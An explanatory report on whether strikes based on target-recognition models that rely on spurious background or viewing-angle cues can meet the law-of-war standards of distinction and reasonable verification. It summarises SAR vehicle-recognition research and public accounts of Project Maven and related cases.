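# Whether Targeting Models That Use Spurious Features Can Meet the Legal Standard of Reasonableness

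## What does the law of war require before an attack?

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, protects people who take no part in the fighting and limits the weapons and tactics that armed forces may use. Many of its detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. States wrote those rules for pilots, gunners and commanders who identified targets by looking at them or at reports about them.

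Software now does part of that looking. A target-recognition model labels objects in sensor data, for example as "tank" or "truck". It sometimes bases the label on something other than the vehicle, such as the mud or trees around it, because the tanks in its training photographs mostly stood in similar places. Engineers call such a cue a spurious feature because it goes with the label in the training data but has no stable link to what the object is. An attacker who relies on the label may be right about the target but have a poor reason for believing it, and the rules on attacks cover the attacker's reasons as well as the result.

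### The rules in Additional Protocol I

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sets out the rules as a sequence. An attacker needs a lawful weapon and a lawful target, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take all feasible precautions. A wrong label mainly undermines the choice of target and the precautions.

The basic rule on targets is distinction. Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, "at all times", and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. *When Civilian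 Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (Schmitt, 2026) restates that civilian infrastructure may be attacked only if it meets both conditions.

Under Article 52(2), a tank qualifies by its nature, while a farm truck can qualify by its use, such as hauling shells to a gun line. A photograph of the truck alone seldom shows whether it is being used that way. Even a perfect vehicle classifier would therefore address only part of the test. It could help identify the object, but it would help much less in determining how people are using it, and not at all in determining the advantage of destroying it.

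Two provisions deal with doubt. Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If an attacker doubts whether such an object is being used for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. This rule fits less neatly when the doubt is whether the shape in an image is a tank or an excavator, because it addresses doubt about how a normally civilian object is being used. Doubt about the people inside still brings in Article 50(1), but the duty to verify the target matters most in that situation.

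Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon or tactic that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. It is also indiscriminate if it may be expected to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage.

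Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible ..." that the target is a military objective and neither a civilian nor a civilian object. This duty to verify falls on people according to their role, and it continues after the order to strike. Article 57(2)(b) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one.

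How much an attacker must check depends on the word "feasible", which the Protocol leaves undefined. Two protocols to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances of the time, humanitarian as well as military. Many states read Article 57 in the same way, and Queguiner's study of the article's precautions also treats them as duties limited to what is feasible. A headquarters that plans a strike over three days can check far more than a patrol under fire can, and several military manuals require the headquarters commander to seek the best intelligence obtainable. A post in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series from the US Military Academy at West Point, observes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed along with new ways of gathering information and combining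 data. An army that acquires drones and image analysis may therefore have a greater duty to check its targets before it fires.

### States outside the treaty

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed it. Some of the armed forces most likely to use target-recognition models therefore belong to states that are not bound by the Protocol as a treaty.

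Customary law fills most of that gap. A customary rule binds states even if they have not signed a treaty containing it, because states in general follow it and accept it as law. Customary law includes distinction, the two-part definition of a military objective, the ban on indiscriminate attacks, the rule on excessive civilian harm and the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. These rules also apply in civil wars, where Additional Protocol I does not.

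The presumption of civilian status has been contested. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, in its original 2015 text, denied that customary law contained any such presumption, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). Since July 2023 the department has described a legal duty to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The same revision lets an attacker proceed despite some doubt. The decision-maker must then act in good faith on the information available at the time and must have taken feasible precautions to verify, according to a post on uncertainty in *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. The two rules are compatible because the presumption is the attacker's starting point, and the permission applies to doubt that remains at the end. How much doubt may remain is a harder question,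 and it is disputed.

### A breach, a crime and an unlawful weapon

After a strike on the wrong target, people tend to run together several questions that have separate answers.

One question is whether the state broke the law. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes reparation for their violations. If a planning staff skips a check that it could easily have made, the state has breached the duty to verify, even if nobody on the staff meant to harm civilians. Arguably, the state has breached that duty even if the target turns out to be a tank.

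Criminal guilt is a narrower question because it depends on the person's state of mind. In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) held that the crime of attacking civilians requires wilful conduct, which includes recklessness but not negligence. A careless mistake can therefore put a state in breach without making any individual guilty of that crime.

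Article 36 obliges each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective is prohibited outright. Most weapons pass this review, and the law then regulates how people use them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* bases its defence of autonomous weapons on this point. Its example is an anti-tank weapon that picks its own targets and may hit heavy construction machinery that civilians are operating in the area. That risk makes particular uses suspect, but it does not make the weapon unlawful, since a commander can use it elsewhere.

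The argument holds only if the commander can foresee the error. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* assumes reliable systems whose failures are fairly predictable. Mistaking an excavator for a tank is a predictable failure because the two look alike. But if a model responds to the scenery, a commander who knows exactly which vehicles are in the area may still be unable to predict which of them it will classify as tanks.

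### What a reasonable attacker could believe

An attacker may strike only if a reasonable person in the same circumstances, with the same information, could believe that the target was a military objective. The attacker must also have done what was feasible to obtain and check that information, so not knowing a fact that a simple check would have revealed is no excuse.

The first sentence closely follows the wording of the ICTY judgment, and the second restates the Article 57 duty. Military lawyers often speak of the "reasonable commander". In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) calls this a relatively subjective standard that gives commanders, operators and soldiers significant leeway in applying the rules.

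The standard applies to the decision at the time it was made, not to the outcome. American lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a German general whom a US military tribunal tried after the Second World War. People can act only on what they know or could find out, so a rule that condemned every wrong guess would give them no guidance when they had to decide. Judging by outcomes would also make lawfulness depend on luck. A gunner who fired blindly into a village and happened to hit an ammunition truck would have acted lawfully, while a crew that spent an hour checking and was then deceived by a decoy would have broken the law. Lawyers call a wrong belief about what the target was a mistake of fact, and a reasonable mistake does not by itself make the attack unlawful. Nasu (2025) similarly argues in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* that rocket attacks that destroy civilian housing are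 not always indiscriminate, let alone war crimes, because the obligations depend on context, including the information available at the time.

The same reasoning also works against the attacker, because hitting a real tank does not show that anyone had good grounds for the strike.

### From sensor to strike

When a drone's camera films a tracked vehicle beside a line of trees, each frame is a grid of numbers that record brightness and colour at each point. The target-recognition model passes those numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Engineers fixed the settings of those layers earlier by showing the model thousands of labelled images and adjusting it until its answers matched the labels. The model then outputs a box around the vehicle, a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.93".

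The score measures how strongly the image matches the patterns that the model learned to associate with "tank". A score of 0.93 means a 93% chance that the object is a tank only if someone has tested the model in similar conditions and found that about 93% of objects with that score were tanks. The model gives no reason for the score. Vestner lists several systems that do this kind of work, including Project Maven, a US programme that detects, classifies and tracks objects in drone video, and the TALIOS targeting pod on the French Rafale fighter.

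A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a human who decides. The software checks the score against a threshold, attaches coordinates and adds the vehicle to a list. An analyst then looks at the frame, perhaps alongside earlier footage or intercepted radio traffic, and a commander weighs the expected civilian harm and the choice of weapon before approving or refusing the strike. At least two people therefore form a belief about this particular vehicle, and how good their grounds are depends on the evidence they saw. An analyst who can make out a turret and a gun barrel has grounds independent of the model's label. If the analyst sees only a grey smudge and accepts the label "tank", the label is their only ground, and a commander who reads only the list relies on the same label second-hand. Vestner counts over-reliance on a system's recommendations, called automation bias, among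 the main challenges of using AI in targeting.

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in substance defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) explains that the directive separates these from semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons fall between the two and can run the whole attack while a person watches and may step in. In mid-2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, so its wording may change. Israel's Harpy drone could already detect and attack radar emitters in the early 1990s. Hardware alone does not determine a weapon's category. Anduril says its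 Altius drone can carry out the entire mission, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call on each target.

If an autonomous weapon processes the same frame, the human decisions come before launch, when a commander chooses the type of target, the area and how long the weapon may search. At that point the commander believes that whatever the weapon identifies as a tank in this area this afternoon will be a tank, which is a belief about a class of things. Then the camera records the vehicle beside the trees, the model returns "tank, 0.93", the score clears the threshold and the weapon dives. Nobody looks at the frame before impact, so nobody forms a belief about that particular vehicle. Unless a data link stays open, nobody can notice the error and cancel the attack as Article 57(2)(b) requires.

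The distinction between the two cases can become unclear after launch. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm then searches for individual tanks, a human judgment about particular vehicles has become a judgment about a type of vehicle, and the directive does not make clear whether the operator's original selection still covers them.

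In either case, whether the attack was lawful depends on a person's grounds for believing the target was military and on what that person did to check them. The model provides a label and a score, but neither shows whether the model relied on the turret or the treeline.

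## How do target-recognition models come to rely on the wrong feature?

Suppose an army photographs its tanks at the edge of a wood and its trucks at a depot, and engineers train a model on the labelled pictures. Training adjusts the model's settings until its answers match the labels, but nothing in that process specifies that a tank has tracks, armour and a gun. Trees distinguish the two groups of pictures as well as turrets do, so if trees are easier to learn, training will strengthen the model's response to trees.

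Engineers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a spurious feature because that feature is enough to score well in training. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gave the first general account of it under that name, but the phenomenon is older. The paper lists earlier names for it, including the "tank legend", an often repeated and probably untrue story about an army network that learned to recognise the weather in its photographs instead of the tanks.

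### Why the easiest cue wins

Most image classifiers learn by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy. If the model gives the correct label a probability of p, the penalty for that picture is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and only 0.01 when p is 0.99. The correction to the output score shrinks too, in proportion to 1 − p. Once the model can reach a p of 0.99 on nearly every training picture by using the trees alone, further training does very little to make it use the turret. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual method of adjusting a model's settings also favours simple functions over complicated ones.

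Researchers showed how a network can learn the wrong feature by training a small one on drawings of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were. Sorting by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) would have worked equally well on the training pictures, so the network's design determined which rule it learned. A convolutional network, which scans for the same patterns everywhere in the picture, could not have learned to sort by position.

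Ordinary testing does not expose a model's reliance on the wrong feature. Engineers usually shuffle their pictures, train on most of them and keep the rest for the test. If all the tanks were photographed in the same wood, the test pictures show that wood too, and a model that responds to trees scores as well as one that responds to turrets. Their performance differs only when someone uses them in places or conditions unlike those in the training pictures.

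Image-recognition models can learn to rely on features that often appear with the target in their training images. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grass but not on a beach, and a network that labelled an empty green hillside as grazing sheep. A model for detecting pneumonia in X-rays learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make predictions. It did poorly on scans from new hospitals. Collecting more pictures seldom solves this, because cows usually stand on grass in large collections too.

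### Radar images and the MSTAR benchmark

Researchers have documented the problem in synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images of military vehicles since 2004. To make a SAR image, an aircraft or satellite sends microwave pulses towards the ground and records the echoes as it moves. A computer combines the echoes from many points along the flight path, which gives as much detail as a much longer antenna would. SAR works at night and in any weather.

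Each point in a SAR image records how strongly that patch of ground or metal returned the radar signal. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides a typical image into three regions. The target is a cluster of bright points. A dark shadow lies behind it, where the vehicle blocked the radar beam. Everything else is clutter, the speckled return from grass, soil or trees. The image has no colour and no complete outline, and an untrained person cannot tell one vehicle from another. Fewer people can therefore check the label by eye, which makes human review a weaker safeguard with radar than with a clear drone photograph.

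The standard collection of such images is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA produced in the 1990s. It covers ten vehicles, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Engineers usually train a model on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks now classify about 99% of the test images correctly. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on MSTAR.

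The vehicles stood on flat grassland. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment for Clutter Robust SAR Target Recognition* that the collectors often took all the images of one vehicle type against the same patch of ground. Grass returns a stronger or weaker echo depending on its height, density and water content. Li and colleagues measured the difference with the signal-to-clutter ratio, 20 × log₁₀(average target brightness ÷ average clutter brightness). The ratio varied between vehicle types in much the same way in the training and test images. A network could therefore narrow down the vehicle type from the brightness of the grass.

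### What researchers found when they hid parts of the image

Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) found that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting background clutter that MSTAR's training and test images had in common. They warned against assuming that the scores would hold in real conditions. This work came years before deep networks took over the field, so the problem is not unique to deep learning. Shaya (2026) recounts it in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* and treats the effect as settled since then.

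Deep networks can also learn to identify a vehicle from the background of its image. In *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained a network on images that contained only background clutter. It identified the type of the missing vehicle more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten types.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* (2020), Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole MSTAR images and then blacked out parts of the test images. The network correctly classified 98% of whole images, 27% with the vehicle blacked out, and 33% with the background clutter blacked out but the vehicle and its shadow still visible. Removing the background therefore lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the vehicle.

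The results behind these averages varied widely by vehicle. The network identified the ZSU anti-aircraft vehicle 99% of the time from the vehicle region alone. Without the clutter, its score fell from 97% to 17% for the T-72 tank and from 100% to 5% for the BTR-70 personnel carrier, which it identified 70% of the time from clutter alone. A single accuracy figure would not show a commander that the network identified one vehicle by its structure and another by the ground it stood on. The network also scored 97% on the ZIL truck from clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suspect that it may output "ZIL" whenever it has little to go on. Such a default would be dangerous in a targeting system if the default label were a tank.

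The fall to 33% probably overstates how much the network relied on clutter. None of its training images had a black surround, and an unfamiliar image can cause errors whatever cue a network normally uses. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem in 2023 by putting different real clutter into the test images. According to Shaya, accuracy then fell to between 50% and 60%, a loss of about 40 points from changing only the clutter.

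Another objection is that some of what a mask removes as clutter may be a legitimate cue. Radar pulses can bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return, and some of those echoes appear outside the vehicle's outline. Belloni and colleagues point out that these echoes carry information about the vehicle's height and structure.

### Shaya's masking experiments

Shaya's study deals with both objections and extends the tests to a much newer collection. Shaya used a modern image network called ConvNeXt, which had already learned from a large set of ordinary photographs, and trained it separately on four kinds of input:

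- the whole image
- the background only, with a black square over the vehicle
- the vehicle only, with everything outside the square in black
- the mask's position only, with no image content at all

Shaya trained and tested each network with the same kind of mask, so each had already been trained on images with black areas. The square was the same size in every image of a given test, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. The position-only input was used to test whether a network could identify the vehicle's type from its place in the image. Shaya trained every network three times from different random starting points and reported the average.

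MSTAR images in this study measure 128 by 128 points, with the vehicle in the centre. The network identified 99.1% of whole images. When the central 96 by 96 points were blacked out, a network trained on the remaining frame of clutter, 16 points wide, still got 73.3% right. With a smaller mask of 64 by 64 points, the figure was 74.9%. This small difference does much to answer the objection about bounced echoes. Such echoes should weaken with distance from the vehicle, yet accuracy was only 1.6 percentage points lower when the larger mask left only the edge of the image.

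Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. It contains drone-borne radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil. They contrast this variety with MSTAR's single kind of scene and its false link between target and background. In the standard test, the network identified the vehicle type in 90.8% of whole images and 63.3% of images without the vehicle, compared with 2.5% by chance. The network scored 5.2% on the position-only input, so the vehicle's position in the image explains little of the result.

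Using five settings did not break the link between a vehicle and its background. A likely reason is the way Liu and colleagues divided the images. They randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to testing, within the same settings. Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates. A random division puts some of them in each set, so the test probably includes many patches of ground that the network processed in training.

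| ConvNeXt, average of three seeds | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle square only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, usual test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same settings | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new settings | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

Shaya trained a fresh network on images with the vehicle masked out, so the 73.3% figure measures how much a network can learn from the ground alone. A network trained on whole images might use the ground less, because it also has the vehicle. Belloni's black masks and Geng's swapped clutter test this more directly, since both studies used networks trained on whole images, and both found large losses in accuracy. Both kinds of evidence on MSTAR therefore support reliance on the background, although they do not give one agreed figure for its extent.

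### What happens in a new setting

Liu and colleagues also designed an official scene-change test, in which engineers train a network on the two simple settings, sandstone and bare soil, and test it on the city, factory and woodland. In Shaya's experiment, the network correctly classified 96.8% of held-back images from the training settings but 22.8% of images from the new settings.

The background helped the network in familiar settings but hurt it in new ones. A network that received only the background scored 75.6% in the familiar settings and 6.9% in the new ones. A network that received only the square around the vehicle scored 30.8% in the new settings, 8 points better than the network that received the whole image, and the gain held in all three settings. The rough texture of a factory yard may resemble the sandstone on which a particular van stood during training, and the model then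 raises the score for that van.

The whole-image network lost 74 points when the setting changed, and removing the surroundings recovered only 8 of them. Buildings and trees change the image of the vehicle itself. They can block the radar beam, and because radar sorts echoes by distance, the return from a tall tree can fall on top of the vehicle in the image. Shaya's vehicle squares also still included a good deal of ground. Each was 80 pixels on a side, while the typical vehicle's box was 45, so about two-thirds of a typical square lay outside the box. Relying on a spurious background is therefore a proven cause of failure in new places, but a model without that fault could still fail there badly.

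Official results from Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. Eight networks using only echo strength scored between 12.9% and 33.6% on the scene-change test. ConvNeXt scored 16.5% in Liu's results and 22.8% in Shaya's, so the training recipe also affects the score.

### A model trained on radar images relied more on the background

SARATR-X's developers trained the network to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images before anyone taught it to recognize vehicle types. One might hope that this experience would lead it to focus on the vehicle. Shaya repeated the masking tests with SARATR-X.

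On whole images, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt both scored 99.1% on MSTAR, and they scored 91.3% and 90.8% on ATRNet-STAR. On images without the vehicle, SARATR-X scored higher than ConvNeXt with every seed, averaging 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. A buyer who compared only the usual benchmark scores would see almost no difference between the two models.

In the new settings SARATR-X got only 16.8% right, and again it did better with the surroundings blacked out, at 26.1%. It is uncertain which of the two networks does better after a scene change, because Liu and colleagues found SARATR-X slightly ahead of ConvNeXt. Both studies found that radar training did not solve the problem. Shaya suggests that filling in missing pieces of radar images mostly teaches a network about terrain, since terrain covers most of each image, but has not tested the idea. The comparison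 also covers only one radar-trained network and one training recipe. As before, the background-only figures measure only what the network can extract from the ground when it has nothing else.

### The viewing angle can become a cue

Besides the background, these collections have another spurious feature, the angle at which the radar looked down. Shaya also tested this angle, holding the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

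Another experiment imitated an army that has reference images of most vehicles from every angle but lacks some angles for a few. Shaya trained a network on 30 vehicle types at 15 and 60 degrees and on another 10 types at 15 degrees only, then tested it at 60 degrees. The network identified 9.0% of the images of those 10 types correctly, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60 degrees. The other 30 types had no more training images than before, but half of them now came from the test angle. The network assigned 89.5% of the images of the 10 types to one of the 30 types it had been trained on at 60 degrees, where evenly spread guessing would have given 75%. Shaya attributes this to the look of a steep image having itself become evidence for those 30 types.

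When an entry is missing, the model therefore gives the name of a different vehicle instead of "unknown". Shaya's 40 vehicle types are all civilian, so the model never labelled an image as a tank. But if an army's steep-angle images were all of military vehicles, the same mechanism would make the model more likely to label a civilian truck as military when it is seen from above.

### Sorting vehicle types is a different task from telling civilian from military

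None of the scores above measures how often a model labels a civilian vehicle as military, the error that the duty to verify is meant to prevent. MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR both test whether a network can sort vehicles into a list of types. Every ATRNet-STAR type is civilian, so a wrong answer there may be no worse than mistaking one small car for another. The 22.8% score across 40 types would also be a poor guide to performance on an easier, coarser choice such as tank or truck. MSTAR's ten types include a bulldozer, so a network could confuse a tank with construction machinery, the kind of mistake that defenders of autonomous weapons discuss. But the scores that Belloni and colleagues and Shaya report show only how often the network was right, not which wrong label it gave.

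Liu and colleagues combined the two collections in one test of 50 types, on which the best network scored 85.2%. They reported only overall accuracy, not how often civilian vehicles were mistaken for military ones. Those errors would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the military images came from an American radar in the 1990s and the civilian ones from a Chinese drone three decades later, so a network could separate the two groups by image style. A sound test would need images of civilian and military vehicles taken on the same ground with the same sensor.

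Most weapons and drones also carry cameras or heat sensors, and the cow and hillside examples show that shortcuts arise in ordinary photographs. In *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied systems that detect distant moving objects only a few pixels wide in infrared images, for uses such as missile warning. They report that a common design, which feeds fine image detail straight through to the output, generalises markedly worse to unfamiliar datasets, and they attribute this to shortcut learning. Their remedy keeps this connection but blocks training corrections from flowing back through it. On one public dataset, average precision was 71.6 without the connection, 81.4 with an ordinary one and 82.9 with the blocked one. Blocking accounts for only 1.5 points of the gain, so the figures are weak evidence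 of how much damage the shortcut does. Zhang and colleagues call the effect of shortcuts on this task largely unexplored.

### How far the remedies work

The most direct remedy is to cut away the surroundings and train on the vehicle alone. When the setting stayed the same, this lowered the accuracy of Shaya's network on MSTAR only slightly, from 99.1% with whole images to 98.5%. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) instead found a gain on MSTAR, with accuracy falling steadily as more background was included. The two studies used different networks and training methods, which may explain the disagreement. When the scene changed, cutting away the surroundings helped Shaya's network by the 8 points already described.

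In the field, however, a system has to find the vehicle before it can crop the image around it. Human annotators drew the boxes in ATRNet-STAR using ordinary photographs and records of where each vehicle was parked. An attacker would have to rely on a detection model, which can also fail in cluttered places. Cropping out the treeline would also remove evidence that a human would want, such as shells stacked beside a truck, which may be the only sign of its military use.

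Other researchers keep the background but try to make it useless for telling vehicles apart. Li and colleagues rescaled the clutter in each training image so that every vehicle type had a similar ratio of target to clutter brightness. A feature-attribution method showed that the networks then relied less on clutter, though the larger ones still picked up its texture, which rescaling doesn't change. Peng and colleagues generated versions of each image with mixed clutter and trained the network to represent them all alike. Belloni and colleagues simply shifted the images at random during training so that the vehicles' positions varied. This raised accuracy on MSTAR from 95.5% to 98.2% and made the network depend more on the vehicle and less on the ground.

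Dong and colleagues chose a more mathematical route, causal regularisation. They treat the background as a confounder, a factor that affects the answer without being part of the true cause. Their aim is to estimate the label Y that would follow from the vehicle's features X_f if the background had no say, which they write as

P(Y | do(X_f)) = Σᵢ P(Y | X_f, Fᵢ) P(Fᵢ).

Each Fᵢ is one group of the features the network extracts. The method multiplies the features in each group by weights, which should be large for features of the vehicle and small for features of the ground, and then averages the predictions over all groups equally. The resulting term is added to the usual training penalty and can be used with existing networks. Dong and colleagues report improved accuracy on MSTAR. This is weak evidence that the method stops a network from relying on the ground, because MSTAR's test images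 share their ground with the training images, and a network that still used the ground would lose no accuracy.

HDANet, a network that learns to outline the vehicle while learning to name it, had the best result on the official scene-change test. It scored 33.6% overall, so it still misidentified about two images in three. In woodland it scored 27.6%, while the other seven networks of its kind scored between 2% and 7%. On the ordinary test, HDANet's 89.1% placed it only fifth of the eight, well behind SARATR-X at 96.4%. An army that chose by the ordinary test would have picked SARATR-X, which got 19.5% right in new settings. Liu and colleagues say they have found no good method for handling changes of scene or angle.

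Shaya proposes two measures that take less work but do not repair the model. One is to publish background-only and vehicle-only scores beside every accuracy figure, which takes two extra training runs for each test. The other uses the viewing angle, which a radar operator always knows. The system can calculate how far that angle is from the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle and send the new image to an analyst when the gap is large.

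Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a change of conditions can be hard to detect in practice, but they describe a way to look for one. Engineers train a second classifier to tell the new images from the training images. If it succeeds, the target-recognition model is working in conditions that its training did not cover, although the classifier cannot show whether the difference affects the labels.

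## Have wars produced errors of this kind?

No public inquiry has traced a strike to a spurious feature. The public record contains a few accuracy figures for military models, an experiment that an Air Force general described in 2021, a count of civilian deaths in Somalia before and after an AI system was introduced there, and the bombing of an Iranian school that an American database still listed as part of a naval base. A model that relied on scenery could have contributed to some of these cases, but nobody has published evidence that would show whether one did.

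Suppose a strike destroys a farm truck that the targeting software listed as a tank. The model may have learned a shortcut and responded to the treeline behind the truck. Or it may have learned sensible cues, such as the outline of a hull, but failed because snow or a steep camera angle distorted them in ways its training didn't cover. The list may also have held stale data, such as an old sighting of a tank that had since left the field, in which case no model may have analyzed the truck at all.

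A new photograph reveals an outdated entry, and training pictures taken in snow may help a model that has never processed snow. A model can still rely on a shortcut such as the treeline after both remedies, because the new photograph shows the same treeline. Shortcuts and unfamiliar conditions are also hard to tell apart, since both reduce accuracy in a new place. Shaya could separate them in the laboratory by blacking out the vehicle or its surroundings, but field reports usually include only the drop in accuracy.

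### Project Maven's accuracy figures

Project Maven has the longest public record of any target-recognition system. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that the civilian-harm monitor Airwars published with The Intercept, describes its two parts. One is a set of computer-vision algorithms trained on drone and satellite images. The other is the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which combines many data feeds on one screen. A wrong target can therefore come from a model's error on an image or from a bad record that the software merely displayed.

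The earliest accuracy figure for Project Maven's algorithm is also the highest. A week after combat trials began, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) dates the system's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017. It also reports that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions.

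Manson's figures and the 80% can both be right if the early trials took place over ground like that in the training footage, which included thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia. That would match the sharp drop in performance that researchers have measured when they move a radar model to a new setting. But neither report defines "accuracy", so the figures may not measure the same thing.

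According to The Kyiv Independent, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and the US military's Project Maven about 60%, but Maven's figure fell to about 30% on a snowy day. The snow figure comes from a Bloomberg story that OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) summarised on 29 February. The story opens with a 2020 exercise in which a program scanned satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps confirmed the choice, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

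Snow hides tracks, softens outlines and changes how warm a vehicle looks against the ground, so even a model that didn't rely on spurious features could lose accuracy in it. A model that had learned to associate tanks with mud or dry grass would lose accuracy too. The 30% figure is good evidence that Maven was working outside its training conditions, but it isn't evidence for or against a shortcut.

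The published Maven figures also do not include a rate for civilian vehicles labelled as military, which is the error that matters most under the law. The share of tanks that a model identifies correctly does not measure how often it calls something else a tank. A model that labelled every vehicle "tank" would score 100% on that measure and would be useless for distinction.

They are also old. Manson's appeared in 2026 but describe the first models, and Bloomberg's date from early 2024, two years before the United States used Maven in its war with Iran. The Pentagon has made the Maven Smart System a permanent programme, which secures its use across the armed forces.

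### The Air Force experiment of 2021

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a December 2021 article in Defense One, describes an experiment recounted by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer. Engineers first gave a target-recognition program images from a sensor that looked for a single missile from an oblique angle, then images from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the second set of images, the program was correct about 25% of the time.

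Simpson worried more that the program was 90% confident in its answers, and called it "confidently wrong". An operator who trusted that score would expect about 10 wrong labels in every 100 and would get about 75.

Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. By that account, the model was operating outside its training conditions, and its failure resembles the viewing-angle failures that Shaya later measured in radar images. The program may also have used the angle itself as a cue, but the published account describes no test for that. The experiment involved no strike, and the Air Force discovered the problem because it knew the right answers, which crews in combat often don't.

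### Somalia before and after Maven

To find out whether civilian harm changed after Maven reached Somalia, Shabibi compared the two years before December 2017 with the two years after, using Airwars's records of alleged US strikes there since 2007. Airwars gathers claims from American and Somali news media, US military statements, human rights groups, freedom-of-information requests and Somali Twitter posts, according to *Appendix A* (2023), a dataset drawn from its records.

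| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier average toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the greater number of strikes and 19 to a higher toll per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the counts are small, with about 9 such strikes before and a little over 30 after. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a rise of that size in the share roughly one time in four or five.

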